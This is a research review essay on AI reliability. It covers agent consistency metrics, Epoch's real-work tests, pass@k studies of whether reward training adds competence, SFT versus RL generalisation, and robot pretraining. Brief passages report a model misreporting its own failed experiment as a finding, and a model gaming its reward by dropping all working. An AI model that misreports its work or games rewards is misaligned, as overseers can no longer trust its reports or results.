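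Good calibration alone can be of little use. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, takes this into account. This agent would score 0.79, while an equally accurate agent that stated 95% confidence on its correct answers and 30% on its wrong ones would score 0.97.

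The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more between attempts.

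Rewording a request often hurt performance more than a broken tool did. When requests were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so it usually chooses the same ones even if it slightly misreads the request. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

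Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but point out that current agents do fail and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks. The consistency formula makes progress look slower than it might to a user. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency on it. If a newer version succeeds half the time, the task's true consistency falls to zero, although most users would prefer the newer version. Agents may therefore be inconsistent on some tasks only while they are learning to do them.

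The study was also limited to one set of supporting software per benchmark, and another set might give different results. The researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models' answers where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

None of the twelve metrics measures whether an agent pursues the intended goal in general. The compliance metric comes closest, but it covers only the rules the researchers listed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

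The results also don't show whether the inconsistency comes from pretraining, later training or the software around the model. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, which the researchers take as a sign that developers trained for them, but they can't confirm this because the developers don't disclose their methods.

Newer models are more dependable on at least some work. The AA-AnalystAgent benchmark requires a model to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

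### Open-ended work

Current models can do substantial work in settings with little direct precedent. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the controls, and wrote six playable games on its first try. Anthropic gave the same model an empty folder and asked for an operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced one that runs on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

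These are individual successes, chosen after they happened. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if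 an employee had submitted it.

In an experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style but put everything into one cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt.

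Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Testing robustness means comparing a model's performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Epoch's tasks have no familiar version to compare against, so failures on them are not necessarily evidence of poor robustness. A model might fail to design a good chart because the house style is new to it, or because it is not a good designer in any style.

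In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a machine-learning technique that would match the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. The researchers in that paper had found a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models knew the field well, so the test shows a limit on invention more than on coping with unfamiliar material.

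Success also varies greatly within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by task type, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

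Pretraining could explain why language models do better at coding than at open-ended research, since the web contains far more code than accounts of how to choose a research question. Reward training could also explain the gap, because developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests but have no such check for a well-chosen question. Either cause would produce the same gap, so we can't use the scores of finished models to tell them apart.

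## Does reward training create new competence or bring out what pretraining learned?

To separate the effects of pretraining and reward training, researchers test the same model before and after reward training, mostly on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. The model has gained competence if it now solves problems that the base model never could, but only reliability if it just solves more often the problems that the base model occasionally solved.

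### How training on checkable answers works

The model writes several answers to the same problem. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. It repeats this for thousands of problems without showing the model a correct solution.

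GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of that answer, and how strongly. If two out of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

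If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The rewards then teach the model nothing about that problem, and the same is true if all eight answers are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, calculate how often a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones, if each answer is right with probability $p$:

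$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

When reward training compares a model's attempts at the same problem, it needs both successes and failures to learn from. A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both if the model solves the problem half the time, about 8% if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0.8% if it succeeds once in a thousand. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve sometimes, and its earlier training largely determines which problems those are.

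### Better at one attempt, no better at 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, asked whether reward-trained models could solve any problems that their base models couldn't. On six mathematics tests, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that had received reward training without supervised fine-tuning first. They let each model try each problem up to 1,024 times and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

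The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems, although the starting models there had generally already had some post-training. Yue and colleagues were runners-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and later work on the question has mostly responded to their result.

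A hypothetical example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B, perhaps because the model now applies A's method to everything.

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
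| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 77% | 25% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts, but the trained model is still the better choice for anyone who needs a right answer on the first attempt.

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems:

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
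|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reward training, the model was far more likely to get the answer on its first try, but it could solve slightly fewer problems when given many tries. This drop did not appear in every test. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, all six solved slightly more problems than the base model within 256 tries (pass@256) on MATH500, an easier test, and one did so on every test. The evidence that reward training made few new problems solvable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made any unsolvable.

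Results on individual problems support this. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

Unlike reward training, fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, clearly raised its pass@k at every k tested. Reward training can only select among the model's own attempts, but a teacher's solutions can contain steps the model would hardly ever try.

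### Twenty-nine repaired problems

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test that reward training appeared to have fixed. A small Qwen base model got them wrong when it gave its most probable answer, and the trained version got them right. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, a single attempt was correct 23.5% of the time, and 16 attempts included at least one correct answer 91% of the time.

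Much of the gain from a short training run came from better formatting. In a related model, which had already had some post-training, the share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The researchers also found that the internal patterns of activity that grew stronger during training mostly marked line breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of new steps. When they strengthened these patterns in the model from before the run, it scored about as well as the trained one.

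Longer training did improve the model's mathematics. Over 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers in any format were counted. Du and colleagues also compared reward training with putting worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, examples raised the accuracy of the model without reward training from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% reached with reward training. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reward training raised it to 61.4%.

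The 29 problems are a small sample from an easy test, and the base model had 1.5 billion parameters. The model could already solve most such problems within a few attempts, so training had little room to make new ones solvable.

### Where reward training extended a model

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all the data, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. In testing, they counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

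On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains reached 42%. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, as one would expect if almost every group of answers contained only failures.

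Reward training also depended on pretraining for the basics. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every length in one story setting, but only on the simplest problems in another. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reward training failed in that setting, even though half of the reward-training problems used it. When the share was 1%, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

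In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) left the model room to improve in another way, by starting reward training early. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and reward training raised this to about 18%. Pass@32 also rose. When they followed the usual order and fine-tuned a checkpoint on written solutions first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reward training then lowered it slightly.

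Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning leads to the narrowing, not reward training itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues trained had skipped supervised fine-tuning. However, Qwen's base models may have had something similar. Zhang and colleagues cite work suggesting that these models respond well to reward training because of a mid-training stage on data close to the later tasks. The studies also differ in the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, whereas some base models in the earlier study needed hundreds to match the reward-trained models.

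The early gains also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores leave those runs out. Reward training helped less on the harder problems of the MATH test. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gains there much larger, while quadrupling the size of the model did not.

Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve problems that gave them no reward. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at or beyond the model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, then trained it with rewards. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

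The new method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five base models, 538 problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts. The new method made 226 of these solvable, but made 38 that the base models had solved unsolvable. Reward alone doesn't explain the gain, because the models also learned something new from the teacher's solutions. The reported comparison includes no model trained only on those solutions, so we don't know how much each contributed.

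The effect of ordinary reward training is small on average but also varies widely. The training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama 3.1's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### Do new combinations of old skills count?

A base model may have all the skills a task requires and still never combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether reward training can get a model to combine them, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

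Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same reward training. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reward training.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
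| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none combined them successfully in the test. Reward training then helped only Gemma, because there were rare successes to reinforce that the test had not detected. In the training records, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, with 64 attempts at each.

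Whether Gemma gained new competence depends on why one asks. A user would say it did, because the model can now do something it previously failed to do in 64 attempts. Someone tracing the source of the ability would point out that supervised training had taught both operations. But almost every complex skill combines simpler ones, so hardly anything would be new if combinations never counted. A more useful question is what a model needs before reward training can build the combination. In this experiment, the model had to know both operations and occasionally complete the whole task.

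Testing skills separately can also mislead. Models that had practised skill G only within 300 combinations learned to use it there, but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring individual skills gives better predictions than only checking whether the model ever produces a complete solution.

### What pass@k can show

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess so evenly, but a base model's more varied answers could give it an advantage over many attempts.

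To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to GSM8K problems that the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On difficult AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. Base models also caught up on the programming tests, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test of a program. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though the hand checks covered too few problems to show how much it inflates the scores.

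Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The base models may therefore have already been able to solve some of the problems that Cai and colleagues' method seemed to make solvable. A model also has no fixed set of solvable problems, since the set can grow with the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 with up to 1,024 attempts, while Cai and colleagues found about 12 with 256, although other settings may have differed too.

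Reward training made the model that Du and colleagues tested more reliable, which matters to a pupil who gets one answer and can't check it. The base model would have given such a pupil a wrong answer on about three attempts in four, even though its pass@64 was perfect.

A model can earn a high reward without doing what its trainers intended. In another run, Du and colleagues saw answers to training problems shrink from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to answer these problems without showing any working, although it still wrote full solutions on other tests.

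On long tasks, a gain in reliability can amount to a gain in competence. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raised its per-step accuracy to 99.9%, it would succeed on 37% of attempts, even though it had learned no new kind of step.

This makes it hard to say what the mathematical results of autumn 2026 show about reward training. AI systems solved several problems that had been open for decades. No earlier text contained these proofs, so the systems can't simply have recalled them from pretraining. But the laboratories have not separated the effects of the training stages, and reward training may have supplied new methods or only made familiar steps more reliable. Sampling from the base models probably wouldn't settle the question, because no practical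 test could distinguish a model that finds such a proof once in a billion attempts from one that never could.

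## Does learning from reward carry over to new situations better than learning from examples?

Developers can teach a pretrained model a task with examples or with rewards. Learning from examples, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. If models trained with this loss learned only to repeat their examples, it would be a poor source of robust behaviour. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reached roughly this conclusion about SFT and found that reinforcement learning (RL), which uses rewards, generalised better. Researchers have argued about the result since.

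### A card game and a walk through a city

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. The other is a navigation task in which it follows written directions through real streets, one action at a time. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

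The researchers first gave every model some supervised fine-tuning. They then used equal computing power to train the models further, either on more expert examples or with reinforcement learning, in which a program scored each answer and let the model try again. Afterward, they changed the rules or the appearance of the task.

During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this. With a king, 7, 5 and 4, for example, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule the same formula gives 30, because the king counts as 13, and a correct answer is (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) = 24. For navigation, training used compass directions such as "northwest", while the test allowed only turns such as "slightly left". Other tests changed the appearance, using red cards after training on black ones, or routes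 in cities around the world after training on New York.

| What changed | Task | Before | After more examples | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule | Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Rule | Navigation, text (single steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Rule | Navigation, images (single steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Appearance | Cards, red instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
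| Appearance | Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reward training raised all six scores, while training on more examples lowered them all. But the city test had only 18 routes, so its scores correspond to 3 routes before, 2 after more examples and 14 after reward training. In navigation with images and new rules, the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either kind of training. The gain on cards under the new rule was small, at about 0.5 points when the model had one attempt at each problem and 6 points when it had ten and needed only one to be right.

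Reward training also worked only after the model had trained on examples. Without them, the base model wrote long, rambling responses, such as a Python program to search for the formula. The checking program could find no answer to reward, so every run failed. Chu and colleagues note that other base models may not need training on examples first. Reward training also couldn't fix a model that had seen too many examples. When the prompt allowed only turns to the left or right, such a model still answered "northwest".

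### Staying near the base model

Reward training works with answers the model already gives, which may be why it does less damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves a problem correctly by method A on 30% of attempts and by method B on 10%, and is otherwise wrong. If training keeps the right answers in their existing proportions, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%. If an expert's examples all use B, the model will learn to use B every time. Either way it is now always right, but the expert's examples have moved it further from where it began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

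$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is the trained model's. The divergence is 0.92 for the mixture of A and B, and 2.30 for B alone.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that a basic form of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 0 or 1, converges on the model that diverges least from the starting model, out of all those that always answer correctly. The proof assumes a finite set of answers and puts conditions on which models training can reach.

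They also measured what training does to older skills. They taught a Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can, then tested both on tasks unrelated to the new one. Reward training left the older skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of them. In a small image experiment, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. For language models the figure was 71%. (These measurements swap $p$ and $q$ in the formula.)

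Two of their results suggest that the reward itself isn't what protects old skills. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reward training when the researchers chose labels to minimize the divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a reward-trained model also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap and looked for its cause. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game, examples raised its score by 25.5 points and reward raised it by 60.4. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4 points with examples and rose by 0.5 with reward. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most tests. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting,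 but little or no forgetting remained when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The benefit seems to come from training on answers written by the model as it currently is.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest. Chen and colleagues found that it did not always do so. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher divergence sometimes went with less forgetting, though each comparison used only six measurements. This may be because staying close to the original model on a new task protects an old task only if the two involve similar data, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues.

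### Early gains and later losses

Losing an unrelated skill is different from failing at a new version of the trained task, but the two are connected here because a model can handle the new card rule only if it still follows the prompt. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reran the card game on the same Llama model and tested the model throughout training. Under the new rule, accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving.

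Reward training recovered some of this loss but generally did not exceed the early peak, so stopping supervised fine-tuning earlier would have helped about as much. A developer would struggle to know when to stop, however, because scores under the training rule did not show the loss. Reward training also worked only when it started from intermediate stages of supervised fine-tuning, when the model was right on roughly 40% to 80% of training problems.

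Jin and colleagues suggest that reward helps because many card problems have several solutions. A checking program accepts any of them, but the next-token loss penalises a correct formula if the expert wrote a different one.

### Instructions that never changed

Chu and colleagues tried more varied examples, including mistakes and the checker's feedback, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning itself caused the memorising. But all those examples used the same card rule, so a model could ignore the rule in the prompt and still predict every answer.

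Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of familiar puzzles, but none when the prompt gave the commands new names. When the prompt kept the new names but the checker accepted only the old ones, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the old commands despite the instruction. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

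Using random words as the command names in each training example raised success with unfamiliar names from zero to between 84% and 92%, with no reward and no change to the loss. Similarly, in the regression experiments, small transformers learned to work out the rule from the prompt when the training tasks were varied enough.

Varied instructions were not enough for harder problems. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B solved the card game after different kinds of training. The face cards (J, Q and K) counted as 10 in the familiar version, and the varied examples used other values up to 10.

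| Training | Familiar rule | J, Q, K all count as 5 | J, Q, K count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reward, after a few examples | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

When the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, the model has to read a new rule and also calculate with numbers it didn't see in training. Training on varied rules helped with reading the new rule, and training on worked reasoning helped with both. Chu and colleagues' test combined the two difficulties, so memorised instructions can't be the only cause of the low scores.

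The comparison doesn't fully separate examples from reward, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen model that the researchers had first trained with rewards on the same tasks. Reward training also still did clearly better on five cards with Llama, though not with Qwen. In Sokoban, the reward-trained Llama solved only 43% of familiar puzzles, so outperforming it there is weak evidence in favour of training on examples.

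Lin and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's success rate with one set of new command names from 0% to 77%, but lowered it on familiar puzzles from 92% to 78%. In the card game, none of the penalties raised accuracy above 10% when the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. The penalty preserved some ability to follow instructions but kept the model from learning the task well.

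### Giving both methods the same data

Reward training in effect skips problems on which every attempt fails, while supervised fine-tuning still imitates the expert's answers to them. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed these hard problems from the fine-tuning examples. On four image tests that differed from the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 59.5% after reward training and 62.1% after supervised fine-tuning without the hard problems.

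Reward training also usually uses more data than supervised fine-tuning, with several answers to each problem rather than one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but it came close when given about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reward training had used. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number used in reward training, made the scores equal, perhaps because wrong answers often contain sound steps. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of answers, 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, did better than reward training.

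Some earlier experiments may have stopped supervised fine-tuning too soon to see its benefits. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics often harmed skills other than reasoning, while reward training did not. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found weak transfer after one pass through 20,480 worked solutions. After eight passes, their Qwen3-14B base model had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions, in some cases after an early dip. Jin and colleagues saw an early peak instead, and the difference may come from the data, the model or both. In Ren and Wang's study, weaker models gained little, and the training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

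### The coverage theorem

Hou and colleagues think larger sets of examples help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in their data and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. They then proved a related result for a simplified model.

In the proof, each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method, and the training prompts contain clues to these methods. One method is common in the examples and the rest are rare. Each test prompt contains the clue to a single method, so only that method's answer is right. After reward training, the chance of a wrong answer is at most a constant times $1/K^3$, whichever methods the test uses. Supervised fine-tuning achieves the same bound if every tested method supplies at least $1/\log K$ of the examples for its question. If every tested method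 supplies at most $1/K$, the fine-tuned model is right no more than half the time. The theorem does not cover cases between these limits.

The coverage condition is hard to meet. For example, with 1,000 methods, the limits are about 14.5% and 0.1%. No more than six methods can each supply 14.5% of the examples, so the theorem can't guarantee success on all 1,000. The condition also depends on each method's share of the examples, which adding more data in the same proportions would not change. The theorem therefore supports the idea that coverage matters, but it doesn't show that a larger dataset is enough to provide it.

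Its assumptions also make reward training look easy. The model has one attention layer (the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each word gets) and is trained for a single step. Pretraining has already linked every clue to its answer, and no clue resembles another. The untrained model weights all the clues equally, so reward training can reinforce every method from the start. A real model may never try some of the methods, in which case reward training can't reinforce them.

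### How much is due to the reward?

No study has measured exactly how much each cause contributes to the difference, and the contributions would vary by task. On new instructions, most of the difference comes from the range of cases the examples cover. Randomizing the command names was enough to fix the Sokoban failure, while penalizing the model for moving away from the base model fixed only part of it and made the model worse at the task. The best-supported explanation for the difference in how much models lose older skills is whether they train on their own current answers. When the examples match reward training in source and amount, the experiments show little remaining difference that could be due to the reward itself.

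Reward is still useful for producing such examples. Reward-trained models produced Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning and most of the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Someone who writes examples by hand has to guess which instructions and methods will need to vary. A model trained with reward can find several methods without that guess, provided it sometimes succeeds and a program can check whether it has.

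Training with the same next-token loss produced one model that ignored its instructions and another that used them, so Chu and colleagues' result is weak evidence against learning by prediction and better evidence against training on narrow examples. Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers. Even in these settings, the results can be fragile. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that traced some reported improvements over the usual sequence, training on examples and then on reward, to bugs in the training software.

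## Do robots pretrained on broad data work in places they have never seen?

A robot that folds towels well in one laboratory may fail in a house with dimmer light and a lower table. Broad pretraining could help, as it did for image models. But according to Epoch AI, most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, so we can't assume the robots will work in other settings unless a test shows that they do. Testers also have to specify whether the building, the objects, the task or the robot was new.

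### From images and words to movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The US company Physical Intelligence announced one called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) built it on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters already trained on images and text. They added an "action expert", a network with 860 million parameters that produces the motor commands. They then trained the whole system on recordings of many kinds of robots at work, videos of people doing tasks, and web data such as questions about images.

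The training objective is to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\right]$$

Here $o$ stands for recent camera images and joint positions, $C_t$ for the prompt, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next stretch of movements. The model is trained by imitation learning and predicts 50 movements at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each prediction covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then switches to a new prediction.

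Joint angles vary continuously, so the model can't give every possible movement a probability, as a language model does with words. The action expert instead uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plausible sequence of movements in five steps. This helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, flow matching can produce either path, while the average of the two runs straight into the cup. Flow matching maximises an approximate lower bound on the likelihood, not the likelihood itself. The vision-language part of the model learns separately, by predicting the same movements written as tokens.

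This objective does not distinguish good movements from bad ones. A model trained on recordings of clumsy movements will learn to move clumsily, so developers have often discarded poor recordings.

### Labels that describe good work

Ai and colleagues kept the poor recordings, including failures, and described their quality in the prompt. For example, a training prompt for peeling vegetables includes the task, the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the whole recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. People assigned the scores and marked the mistakes. A quarter of the training examples also included subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the current step. When the robot is working, a separate model can generate these images from the instruction and the current camera view.

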